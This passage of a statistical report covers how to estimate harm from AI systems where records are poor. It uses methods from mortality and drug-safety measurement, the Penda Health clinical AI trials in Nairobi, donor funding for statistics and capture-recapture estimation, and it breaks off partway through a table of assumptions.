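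*Limitations to current methods to estimate cause of death* used a stricter standard, full autopsies of 316 people who had died in a hospital in Maputo, Mozambique. The InterVA program missed every death from tuberculosis and identified only a third of malaria deaths. It attributed 26 maternal deaths to eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, when only four women had died of it. Attending doctors supplied the answers from medical records, so the study tested only the program, not relatives' memories, as *Verbal Autopsy as a Tool for Defining Causes of Death* notes. That review found only two studies that had compared verbal autopsy with conventional autopsy.

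Errors of this size distort trends as well as totals. Suppose a program recognises 33 per cent of malaria deaths and wrongly labels 5 per cent of other deaths as malaria. If malaria causes 10 per cent of deaths, the program reports 7.8 per cent. If a campaign then cuts the true share to 2 per cent, the program reports 5.6 per cent, so a fall of four-fifths looks like a fall of less than a third. Chandramohan notes that researchers who know the error rates can sometimes correct for them. Here they would subtract 5 percentage points from the reported share and divide by 0.28, the difference between the two rates, which recovers the true figures. Nobody has measured such error rates for the police who answered INTERPOL's survey on AI, so researchers cannot correct those answers this way.

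Interviewers could also ask whether the family or the clinic had consulted an AI system. This would cost little, but most relatives would not know what software a nurse had used.

### Watching a few places closely

A health and demographic surveillance site avoids the missing denominator by covering a small area completely. Staff first list everyone who lives there, then return to each household every few months to record all births, deaths and moves. They conduct a verbal autopsy for every death. The Kilifi site covers roughly a quarter of a million people. Because staff have a list of residents, they notice when someone on it is missing, which a clinic cannot do.

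Staff at such a site would also find people like the widow. If a site in the invented country covered 16,000 families, about 1,600 of them would have gone through the ministry's scoring model, and at an error rate of 5 per cent the ministry would have wrongly dropped 80. A national survey of 10,000 households would include about 50 such families, each interviewed once. Site staff would know all 80 by name, along with what they had owned before the refusal, and could see over the following years whether their children left school or fell ill. But researchers choose sites for practical reasons, often near a good hospital, and the attention may make residents healthier. A site is therefore better for noticing a change than for estimating a national total.

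The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance (CHAMPS) network goes further and looks for the physical cause of death. Soon after a stillbirth or the death of a young child, and with the parents' consent, staff use needles to take small samples from the organs. Laboratories examine the samples, and an expert panel uses the results to decide on a cause. *Comparison of causes of stillbirth and child deaths* compares the panel's decisions with InterVA's in seven countries. Agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which counts as poor on this measure. It was lowest in Mali and highest in Mozambique and Ethiopia, so a correction calculated in Mozambique might make the Malian figures worse.

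CHAMPS is too demanding to cover a whole country, but it is still useful for national statistics because a few hundred careful diagnoses can show how wrong thousands of cheap interviews are. The hypothetical ministry could likewise telephone several thousand refused families, then send staff to visit a random few hundred of them to check the telephone answers.

### Monthly totals from clinics

Health ministries get most of their routine data from clinics. Staff keep a paper register of patients, add up the entries at the end of each month, and send the totals to the district office. In many countries the totals now go into DHIS2, free software from the University of Oslo. allAfrica's *When Deaths Go Uncounted* (2026) reports that 43 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region use some digital platform for this.

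Health facility reports are available quickly and cover most of the country, so a sudden jump in measles cases shows up within weeks. But they miss anyone who never reaches a clinic, and staff sometimes have reasons to inflate them, as they did when Gavi tied payments to vaccination counts. Only a quarter of the countries in the 2024 assessment said their facilities could properly check data quality.

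Even accurate monthly totals are of little use for finding harm from AI. A clinic might report that it treated 140 malaria cases in March, but not which of those patients a nurse treated on a chatbot's advice or what happened to them. That would require individual patient records, which only 20 per cent of the countries had in digital form.

### Counting the pandemic's dead

Excess mortality is the number of deaths in a period minus the number expected from earlier years. It doesn't require a cause for each death, so it works even where few people were tested for COVID-19. Suppose a country recorded 9,800 deaths in July 2017, 10,000 in July 2018 and 10,200 in July 2019. The trend predicts 10,600 for July 2021. If 13,000 people died that month, the excess is 2,400, whether the additional deaths were caused by the virus or by full hospitals. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during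 the COVID-19 pandemic* applied this method to 103 countries and territories, using seasonal patterns and a trend from 2015 to 2019.

In May 2022, WHO estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, with an interval from 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. But 84 of the 197 countries had no mortality data to contribute. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky et al., 2022) describes how WHO estimated excess deaths in those countries. The agency used the countries with data to model how excess deaths varied with measures available almost everywhere, such as reported COVID-19 deaths, test positivity rates, temperature and national income. It then put each missing country's values into the resulting equation.

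The equation was fitted to very little data from Africa. According to *Global and National Declines in Life Expectancy*, the only places in sub-Saharan Africa that the 103-country dataset covered at the end of 2021 were South Africa, Mauritius, the Seychelles, and the French territories of Réunion and Mayotte. *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* included only Mauritius from the region.

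A second team's paper, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, used records from 74 countries and territories and hundreds of states and provinces, with a different equation for the places without records. It estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years, with an interval from 17.1 to 19.6 million. The two teams' intervals don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. Each interval assumes that the team's own model is right. WHO's newer estimate is 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021. Its percentages for 2020 imply about 3.6 million in that year, so its total for the first two years is now about 14 million.

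### India's objection

WHO estimated about 4.7 million excess deaths in India, nearly a third of the world total and about ten times the 481,000 COVID-19 deaths that the government had reported. India's health ministry rejected the estimate, objecting that WHO had used a mathematical model for a country with a working registration system and had taken figures for 17 states partly from websites and news reports. Two days before WHO's announcement, India had published its registration figures for 2020, which showed about 475,000 more deaths than in 2019.

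The objection to models would be strong if Chad made it, but it is weaker from India because the estimate drew on registered deaths in those 17 states, including records that journalists had obtained through Right to Information requests. The 2020 figures also could not resolve the dispute, because India's deadliest wave came in the spring of 2021. The 2021 figures, which the government did not publish until May 2025, showed about 10.2 million registered deaths, some 2.1 million more than in 2020. Over the two years, India registered about 3 million more deaths than if both years had matched 2019. Some of the rise may reflect better registration, and some deaths were never registered, so the true excess could be above or below 3 million, but it is very unlikely to have been near 481,000.

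### When a modelled figure is evidence

The estimates for India and Chad come from the same project, but only India's depends much on deaths recorded in the country. If 50,000 more people had died in the 17 Indian states, the registers would have recorded most of them and the estimate would have risen. If 50,000 more people had died at home in Chad without being tested, the estimate would have stayed the same because none of the data WHO put into its equation would have changed. The figure for Chad is a prediction of what usually happens in a country with its income, climate and reported cases. It may be a good prediction, but it is not evidence that Chad did better or worse than such countries usually do.

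If a model uses income as an input when estimating deaths, its estimates aren't independent evidence that poorer countries suffered more, because the equation already includes a relationship between income and deaths.

Researchers can test a model that estimates deaths in countries with poor records by withholding the death data of a country with good records and checking how well the model predicts them from other countries' data. A model that fails should be dropped. Passing is less informative, because only countries with good records can be used for testing, and the model is needed for countries without them. The estimate of deaths worldwide is more reliable than the estimate for Chad, since much of the world total comes from actual counts.

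Some AI figures are predictions like the one for Chad, such as Microsoft's pooled estimate for Guinea-Bissau or a count of harmful chatbot replies that is calculated from American rates.

The simpler part of the method, subtracting expected from observed numbers, transfers better. If the invented ministry's roll normally shrinks by 10,000 families a year but shrinks by 30,000 in the year the model arrives, there are 20,000 extra removals to explain. This calculation can be done without appeals records or an admission from the ministry. It doesn't show that the model was responsible, though, since a lower cut-off would have the same effect.

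### Side effects without a denominator

Drug regulators face much the same problem as people who track AI failures. A trial with a few thousand patients is too small to reveal a side effect that harms one in 20,000, so the harm appears only after the drug is on sale, when different doctors each see one case.

Drug safety systems collect reports of suspected side effects, and nobody has to prove that the drug was the cause. A doctor, patient or company sends a report to a national centre, which reviews it and passes it to VigiBase, WHO's worldwide database in Uppsala, Sweden. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* describes this process and the standard medical vocabulary the centres use to record each reaction.

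VigiBase, WHO's global database of suspected side effects of medicines and vaccines, held 36.5 million reports in October 2023, but only about 1 per cent came from WHO's African region, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. A year earlier, all the low- and middle-income countries in that study had together supplied 1.4 per cent. *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* found that richer countries also tend to report more of the serious reactions to vaccines. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* had to discard large numbers of reports because they lacked basic details, such as when the patient had started the medicine.

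Income does not fully explain the differences in reporting. Eritrea, one of the world's poorest countries, with about 3.5 million people, had sent 7.9 per cent of the African side-effect reports by August 2022. Nigeria, with more than 200 million, had sent 11.5 per cent. Eritrea's reporting rate per person was therefore about 40 times Nigeria's. Eritreans are presumably not 40 times as likely to suffer side effects, so the difference must come mainly from how well each country collects reports.

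With reporting this uneven, the number of reports about a drug reveals almost nothing about how dangerous it is. Analysts look instead at whether a drug and a reaction appear together more often than the rest of the database would suggest:

expected reports = reports naming the drug × reports naming the reaction ÷ all reports

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 name a certain drug and 10,000 name liver failure. If the two were unrelated, about 20 reports would name both. If 80 do, the combination is four times as common as expected, and analysts call this a *signal*. VigiBase's measure adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts before dividing, to avoid false alarms from tiny counts. For one report against an expected 0.1, this lowers the ratio from 10 to 2.5.

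This *disproportionality analysis* doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug, because all reports about the drug share the same exposure. If sales double, reports of liver failure and reports of headaches both double, and the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same if doctors report all of this drug's side effects half as often as they do for other drugs. The ratio does change if doctors become more likely to report one particular reaction to one drug, for instance after a newspaper story. A signal is only a reason to investigate, and it doesn't measure how many patients the drug has harmed.

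The legal aid group in the invented country could use the same calculation. Suppose it has files on 2,000 complaints about all kinds of public services. Of these, 200 concern the scored benefit, and 150 of the 2,000 come from families with metal roofs. If roofs had nothing to do with the benefit, about 15 complaints would involve both. If 60 do, the group has good reason to suspect that the model penalises metal roofs. For this calculation it needs neither the ministry's cooperation nor the number of families scored.

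The approach suits AI because AI systems, like medicines, spread widely before anyone knows their rare failures, and because it tolerates heavy underreporting as long as the underreporting is fairly even. But it depends on things that medicines have and AI systems mostly lack. Patients usually know that they took a drug and can find its name and batch number on the packet, whereas the widow doesn't know that a model scored her, and a provider can replace a chatbot's model overnight without changing the chatbot's name. There is also no worldwide vocabulary for AI failures as detailed as the one for side effects, and most countries have no office to receive reports of AI failures. The method also needs many reports. With 20 reports about the drug instead of 2,000, an excess of the same strength would have meant less than one report of liver failure.

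### An AI tool in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, with about 400,000 patient visits a year. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, into its electronic records. It reviews the officer's notes in the background and shows a green light for no concerns, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red light.

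Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured the tool's effects in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

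| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1–19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together, these figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 50 per cent with it. The ratings are noisy, since two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The doctors also rated the visits from notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care.

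Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60 per cent of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than other patients (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), apparently because they were satisfied to have been given something. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would have missed these patients.

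A later randomised trial at Penda's clinics, run between April and July 2025, made a larger effort to follow up patients (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14, kept trying those who didn't answer, and lost touch with only about 1 per cent. Six Kenyan family doctors then judged whether treatment had failed.

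Treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent of 4,654 without it. But the groups had different mixes of clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, and they make a large harm unlikely. OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI contributed computing credits to Penda but had no part in the research.

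### Did the tool harm anyone?

Korom and colleagues looked for harm in Penda's safety reports, which any member of staff can file. Seven of the 12 reports came from the AI group. AI Consult's advice had not created a new danger in any of them, although in three it had failed to suggest something safer. Two patients had died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. It was running silently for the comparison group, and its log showed several red alerts that nobody could see. The other was an infant in the AI group with a low oxygen level. The tool had recommended oxygen, but because this was early in the rollout, nobody knows whether the officer saw the alert.

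The trial recorded 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Even with no harms attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,600, or some 250 serious harms a year at Penda's clinics. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that studying them would take more than 100,000 patients.

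The amount of harm a review finds also depends on who does it. When Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases from an earlier version of the tool, it found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which shares many researchers with the trial, reports that outside doctors then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent. If that had been the true rate under Penda's definition, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about one in 3,000. The outside doctors must have been stricter, or the tool must have got worse in between. Harmful advice did not necessarily lead to injury, since officers often ignored it. In the trial, doctors rated 4.2 per cent of 1,000 red-alert responses as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

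### Clinics that keep no such records

Penda could look for harm because it had kept electronic notes since 2017 and safety reports since 2020, and it logged every response the tool gave. The studies added a comparison group, follow-up calls and doctors to read the notes. None of this came from Kenya's official statistics. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided the tool was outside its remit. The board also collects the country's reports of drug side effects, but a nurse whose patient is harmed by the tool's advice may have nowhere to report it.

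A nurse at a rural clinic with a paper register might consult a chatbot on her own phone. If the clinic has 750 visits a month and the chatbot's advice raises treatment failures from 2 to 4 per cent, 15 more patients a month will fail to recover. Some will go to another clinic, which will count them as new patients, and some will buy medicine at a market. If a child dies at home, the family will probably not register the death. A verbal autopsy might identify pneumonia, but it would not show that the chatbot's advice had contributed. No record links any of these patients to the advice, and the nurse may never find out that it was wrong.

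Most measurements of harm from clinical AI will come from places like Penda's clinics in Nairobi, which have regular audits and clinical officers who can overrule the software. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards, because there is more to improve. It might also do more harm there, because nobody is checking, and the Nairobi results don't show which effect would be larger.

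The follow-up calls are the easiest of Penda's records to copy because they require a phone number for each patient, not an electronic file. If the rural clinic used the chatbot on randomly chosen days and telephoned every patient two weeks later, it would need about 1,100 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 per cent. Enrolling both groups would take three months, and one person could make the calls, at about 40 each working day. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent would take about 80,000 patients in each group, or nearly 18 years of visits.

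## What statistical capacity programmes achieved

Foreign donors pay for many of the surveys that demographers use to estimate unregistered deaths, and an office that collected reports of AI failures in the invented country would probably depend on donors too. Since the late 1990s, donors have funded programmes meant to leave countries able to produce their own statistics. Evaluations of these programmes are the best available guide to what donor funding for AI monitoring would achieve and how long the results would last.

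### What donors paid for

In 1999 the World Bank helped to found PARIS21, the Partnership in Statistics for Development in the 21st Century. PARIS21 helps governments write a *national strategy for the development of statistics*, a multi-year plan that sets out which censuses, surveys and registers a country needs, who will run them and what they will cost. Donors are meant to pay for parts of the plan instead of each commissioning its own survey.

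In the same year the Bank opened a fund to help countries write and carry out these plans. By the time it closed in 2021, it had made 432 grants worth over $100 million to 149 countries, according to the World Bank's *Trust Fund for Statistical Capacity Building (TFSCB)*. The grants paid for strategies, data collection, experiments with new methods and figures on groups that surveys tend to miss. The average grant was about $230,000. Over 22 years, each country received an average of about $30,000 a year, which might pay a consultant to draft a strategy but not clerks to register deaths in every district.

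Countries could borrow larger sums through STATCAP, a World Bank lending programme. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Data for Development* (2016) identified 291 loans and grants since the 2006 financial year that included money for data, $1.03 billion in all. Bank financing of this kind paid for censuses, surveys, training, data processing and new statistics laws. Heltberg, one of the evaluators, writes in *The Many Faces of World Bank Data* that some governments were reluctant to borrow for statistics and that many chronically underfund their statistics offices.

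International plans set the priorities. The Marrakech Action Plan for Statistics (2004) called for every low-income country to have a strategy and for more countries to hold a census. The UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) then greatly increased the number of indicators countries were expected to report, and the Cape Town Global Action Plan (2017) and the Medellín Framework for Action (2024) followed. The Cape Town plan called on statistics offices to coordinate data across government and beyond it. In a 2021 survey cited in the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, only 17 per cent of responding countries were satisfied with their capacity to do this, and the figure was 8 per cent among low- and lower-middle-income countries.

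### What the evaluators found

The Independent Evaluation Group assesses the World Bank's work and reports to its board. For its study of statistics, the group planned about six country case studies, detailed assessments of projects in Ghana and Kenya, a survey of Bank staff and a review of earlier research. The plan listed Morten Jerven as an adviser and Pali Lehohla, his opponent in the dispute over *Poor Numbers*, as a peer reviewer. It left open whether to survey officials in recipient countries, so the findings may reflect the Bank's view of events more than those officials' view.

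In April 2017, the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group reported that the Bank had been mostly effective at helping countries produce data, less effective at getting them to share it, and least effective at getting governments and citizens to use it. The Bank had also done little for administrative data, according to *Data and Evidence*, the group's summary of its findings. In some countries, data quality fell when grants from the trust funds ended. Heltberg adds that some governments took Bank money to collect data that they then shared with neither the public nor the Bank.

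The consultants Strode, MacAuslan and colleagues had reached similar conclusions nine years earlier in *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Paris Declaration*. They visited Zambia, Niger and Cambodia, reviewed documents from five other countries and studied the British and Swedish aid agencies. They found that donors usually paid for most data collection and that important poverty surveys regularly came out too late to influence the decisions they were meant to inform. Qualified staff were scarce everywhere, and the consultants had heard of one West African country with no qualified statisticians.

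The Bank tried to fix some of these problems with the Statistics for Results Facility, which began in 2009 with British and Dutch money. It gave a few countries larger grants to carry out their whole strategy, in the hope that governments and other donors would add their own money. Ngo and Flatt (2014), in *Statistics for Results Facility*, evaluated the pilot by visiting Nigeria and Rwanda and sending a questionnaire to people involved in eight countries. In the three countries where work was well under way, half the respondents said the facility had played a very significant role in improving the production, quality and timeliness of data. But across all eight countries, only 10 per cent credited it with an increase in domestic funding, and about as many thought the increase would have happened anyway.

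The questionnaire evidence is fairly weak. Only 36 per cent of the people who received it replied, and many of those had benefited from the grants. None of the national units that monitor progress against poverty replied, although they should have been among the main users of the new figures.

In *The Effectiveness of International Development Assistance Toward Statistical Capacity Building*, Kim (2017) looked for an effect across many more countries by comparing PARIS21's records of aid for statistics with the World Bank's old capacity index. Kim's results, reported in *Counting What Counts*, cover 135 countries between 2004 and 2016. More aid per person went with a higher score two years later in countries with an active national strategy, but with a lower score in countries whose strategy had expired or never existed.

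Aid is unlikely to have damaged any country's statistics. More probably, donors sent extra money to countries where a war or a political crisis was already weakening the statistics office, and such countries also tend to let their strategies lapse. An active strategy may be a sign of a government that cares about statistics and would have improved them without aid. The index also gives credit for recent data, so a donor who pays foreign consultants to run a survey can raise a country's score without leaving it any better able to run the next one.

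Scores rose in poor countries, but they rose elsewhere too. According to UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, sub-Saharan Africa's average on the same index rose from 55 to 59 between 2004 and 2011, while the world average rose from 64 to 68, leaving the gap at nine points.

### Why surveys improved more than registers

Donor programmes left more countries with household surveys, censuses, written strategies and public data. The share of SDG indicators with good coverage across countries has risen from about a third to almost 70 per cent, according to the UN Statistics Division. Routine records of births, deaths, crimes and clinic visits improved much less. Glassman and Ezeh (2014), in *Delivering on a Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*, still called such basic measurements "shaky at best" and said statistics offices had limited independence and unstable budgets.

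Shanta Devarajan, then the World Bank's chief economist for Africa, called this situation "Africa's statistical tragedy" in 2011. He blamed weak capacity, scarce money and poor coordination, but suspected that the deeper causes were the political sensitivity of statistics and donors' habit of bypassing the strategies they had encouraged countries to write. Hoogeveen and Nguyen's *Statistics Reform in Africa* (2019) also considers whether national leaders and donors have incentives to support good statistics.

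Donors' needs explain much of what these programmes achieved. A donor comparing child mortality in thirty countries needs a national sample every few years, but a health minister deciding where to send nurses needs recent figures for each district, which a national sample is too small to provide. Strode and colleagues found that donors' priorities often won because "what gets funded gets done". Governments were more likely to pay for economic statistics, which came out on time but mostly relied on outdated methods.

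Sandefur and Glassman, who compared official vaccination counts with surveys, describe a chain in which clinics and schools report to ministries, and ministries report to donors. At each step, people report to whoever pays them, and nobody has much reason to check the figures. Their summary for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, compares school enrolment in administrative records with 46 surveys in 21 African countries. Enrolment grew 3.1 percentage points more in the records, an exaggeration of about a third. They found no such bias outside Africa.

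Donors also wanted reliable routine records. The World Health Organization has long pressed countries to register deaths, and Gavi paid for vaccination counts. Donors failed to get reliable records, probably partly because of the form in which aid arrives. A survey has an end date and a set budget, so it fits a three-year project, but a death register needs a clerk in every district indefinitely, and few donors will pay permanent salaries.

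Staff pay also gives statistics offices a reason to favour surveys over routine data. Surveys usually come with daily allowances for travel and fieldwork. If an officer in the invented country earns $200 a month and a survey pays $25 a day, forty days in the field are worth five months' salary, which gives the officer a reason to put off work on clinic registers. Strode and colleagues found that these incentives gave statistics offices and donors a common interest in surveys, often at the expense of routine data. The effect of allowances is hard to separate from that of donors' priorities, since the same grants determine both what the office works on and what its staff earn. A donor could test the effect of allowances by paying the same rates for checking registers in a few districts and seeing whether the registers improve.

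Some governments may also not want accurate statistics. The Center for Global Development reports that statistics offices sometimes collect the data for a price index but, for political reasons, may not publish the true result. India's unpublished consumption survey may be another example. The Center doubts that lack of money is the main obstacle, given how much data collection has grown.

However, the Statistical Performance Indicators show some of the largest gains in publishing data, where countries should have made the least progress if fear of bad news were the main cause of weak statistics. Governments can still publish a great deal without releasing the few figures that would embarrass them. Kim also found the highest capacity scores in countries that were neither strongly democratic nor strongly autocratic, which would be unexpected if autocrats' secrecy were the main cause. And some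 governments benefit from credible figures. In the mid-2000s Peru had no official poverty estimate and few people trusted its statistics office. With the Bank's help, a committee of experts agreed on a method, and Heltberg credits this with restoring public confidence.

Political reluctance therefore seems to explain why particular figures never appear, or why nobody acts on them, better than it explains the general neglect of registers. In Rwanda, where the government does want statistics, other state bodies must get the statistics institute's approval before they publish a survey. The Center for Global Development attributes much of the country's progress to donors who funded its national strategy rather than their own projects.

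### The Demographic and Health Surveys

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) were among the largest and most useful programmes that donors funded. The programme began in 1984. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was its main funder, and the American company ICF ran it. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, it has carried out national surveys in over 90 countries, roughly every five years in each. Interviewers ask mainly about births, child deaths and the health of mothers and children, but also about schooling, water, HIV and malaria. Because the answers come from families rather than officials, they also provide a check on official records.

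John Wilmoth, the head of the UN Population Division, has measured how much the UN's population estimates depend on the Demographic and Health Surveys. PRB, an American research organisation, published his figures in *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), its report on a conference in May.

| Data used in the UN's 2024 population estimates | Share from DHS, all countries | Share from DHS, least developed countries |
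|---|---|---|
| Deaths of children under five | 16% | 57% |
| Adult deaths | 9% | 48% |
| Fertility | 10% | 24% |

For some countries the surveys supply 80 to 90 per cent of all the data.

In February 2025 the US government, the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program for 40 years, stopped its funding while dismantling USAID. It cancelled a contract with ICF worth $236.8 million that was due to run until 2029, and more than two dozen surveys were halted, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The data already collected stayed online.

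The Gates Foundation stepped in with $39 million over three years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The Gates money is about $13 million a year, compared with some $47 million a year under the American contract, though the two aren't strictly comparable because other donors and some of the countries now pay for individual surveys. By May 2026 ICF had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way. Countries that had never depended on USAID continued without interruption, while others were still looking for money.

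The rescue covers less than the original programme. It has concentrated on household surveys and has not yet extended to the separate surveys of health facilities, which would be a natural place to ask what software clinics use. ICF is also developing AI tools to process data and draft reports. In a test, one tool's first draft of a 16-chapter report on Lesotho was 86 per cent accurate. Such tools could save months of office work, but interviewers would still have to visit the households.

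At the end of 2026, the programme is running on a smaller scale and has no settled funding after the Gates grant ends in 2028. A UN task force plans to propose a long-term arrangement in March 2027, possibly with the world's chief statisticians in charge of standards. Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation told the conference that other donors had been slow to join and said, "I don't really know what the result will be".

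### Funding for statistics at the end of 2026

The cuts reach well beyond one programme. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, reports on a questionnaire sent to statistics offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries between May and September 2025. Of the 65 offices with usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January, including all 11 in low-income countries. These 45 offices listed 181 affected surveys, of which they had cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten.

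Offices that had lost money may have been more likely to respond. If none of the offices that did not respond had lost any, the share with cuts would be 35 per cent instead of 69, which is still a large number of countries. The cuts came from home as well as abroad, and 71 per cent of the affected offices said that their own government had reduced its funding. Those governments were probably short of money, but their cuts do not suggest that many of them will replace donor funding.

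PARIS21 publishes an annual estimate of international support for statistics. Its 2024 edition put the total at $586 million in 2015 and $875 million in 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Funding data and statistics*. The task force cites the 2025 edition, which gives a record $1.145 billion for 2023, up 8 per cent on the year before. That implies about $1.06 billion for 2022, about $185 million more than the previous edition gave. PARIS21 has probably changed what it counts or how it adjusts for prices, so joining the two series would exaggerate the growth in support, as joining GDP figures from before and after a rebasing can exaggerate economic growth.

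The figures also come out about two years late, so nobody knows the total for 2025 or 2026. It has almost certainly fallen, since development aid of all kinds dropped by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest fall on record. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projected fall of another 6.9 per cent in 2026, which would leave aid 28 per cent below its 2024 level. Some funds continue. The IMF's *Data for Decisions Fund Progress Report* (2026) lists eight contributing countries, including China, Japan and Saudi Arabia but not the United States or Britain.

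National strategies were supposed to protect countries from this kind of shock. In 2018, 56 of the 102 countries with a strategy (55 per cent) had adequate financing for it, according to PARIS21 figures reported by IISD (2018), a Canadian research institute. In 2025, after a quarter of a century of capacity programmes, 135 countries were carrying out a strategy and 59 per cent of them had full funding, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 15 per cent did.

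### An AI incident office on donor money

If an AI incident office in the invented country had five staff and cost $150,000 a year, an average grant from the World Bank's old trust fund would keep it open for about eighteen months. The office would need much of that time to become known. If it then closed, recorded incidents would fall to almost nothing even if harm did not.

Donors' priorities would also affect what the office looked for. A foreign donor will probably want figures that are comparable across countries, using the OECD's definitions, and may care most about deepfakes and the large American chatbots. The ministry's scoring model exists in only one country, so no other country would have comparable figures. Unless the office's own managers decided what to investigate, it could produce good reports on election deepfakes every quarter without hearing from the widow. Paying by the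 number of incidents reported would make this worse, for the same reasons that Gavi's payments distorted vaccination counts. If the office spent its money on training workshops with daily allowances, officials would have more reason to attend workshops than to file reports.

Such an office could plausibly still do better than the statistical programmes because it would be much smaller. A death register works only if it reaches every district, whereas an incident office with a telephone line and a few investigators can be useful from its first well-documented case. It wouldn't need a recent census or a thousand interviewers. A poor government could also afford it, though it often can't afford a national household survey.

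It would also have users from the start. Evaluators found that the Bank's statistical programmes did worst at getting anyone to use the data, partly because the people who supplied it rarely got anything back. A family that reports a wrongful refusal wants its money, and the office can ask the ministry to check the case. If the ministry finds that a church paid for the widow's roof and restores her benefit, her neighbours have a reason to report their own cases.

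Eritrea collects far more drug-safety reports per person than Nigeria, which suggests that a very poor country can run a reporting office well. But this is only one example, and AI failures are harder to recognise than drug side effects.

Losing one experienced investigator could halve the number of cases a small office handles. The office would also depend on records kept by others. To check the widow's complaint, an investigator needs the ministry's files on her, and twenty-five years of donor support did least to improve this kind of administrative data. Without such records, a small office could collect complaints but could not settle many of them.

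To find out early whether the office is likely to last, a donor could pay for equipment and training but ask the government to put two of the five salaries in its own budget from the first year. That would cost the government perhaps $10,000 a year. If it will not pay that at the start, it is unlikely to pay for the whole office when the grant runs out.

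## Estimating harm that nobody reported

An incident office with a telephone line hears only from the people who call. Statisticians can estimate how many victims did not call by comparing separate lists of victims or by surveying a random sample of the population.

### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose that in one district of the invented country the legal aid group has listed 60 families whom the scoring model wrongly dropped. A radio station runs a phone-in about the benefit, and 40 wrongly dropped families call. Eight of them are already on the legal aid group's list, so the district has 92 known cases.

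*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap of eight to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Biologists developed the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. In the district, the legal aid clients are the marked fish and the radio callers are the second catch. Eight of the 40 callers, or one in five, were clients. If the callers are typical of all wrongly dropped families, then one in five of all those families is a client. There are 60 clients, so there must be 300 families. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the overlap:

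N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This formula tends to overshoot when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Statisticians usually prefer a version by Douglas Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

The estimate here is 61 × 41 ÷ 9 − 1, or about 277. The standard error is √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))], or about 72. The uncertainty is asymmetric because the total can't be below 92, and a 95 per cent interval that allows for this runs from about 180 to 480. The legal aid group's ascertainment would then be 60 out of 277, or 22 per cent.

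The result depends heavily on those eight families. If 16 had been on both lists, the estimate would be about 146.

### Four assumptions

The calculation is valid only if four assumptions hold. When one fails, the overlap is either too large, which makes the estimate too low, or too small, which makes the estimate too high.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the district | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
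| The population is closed, so the same families are affected throughout | Between the two lists, some families get their money back and the model drops others | Too small | Too high |
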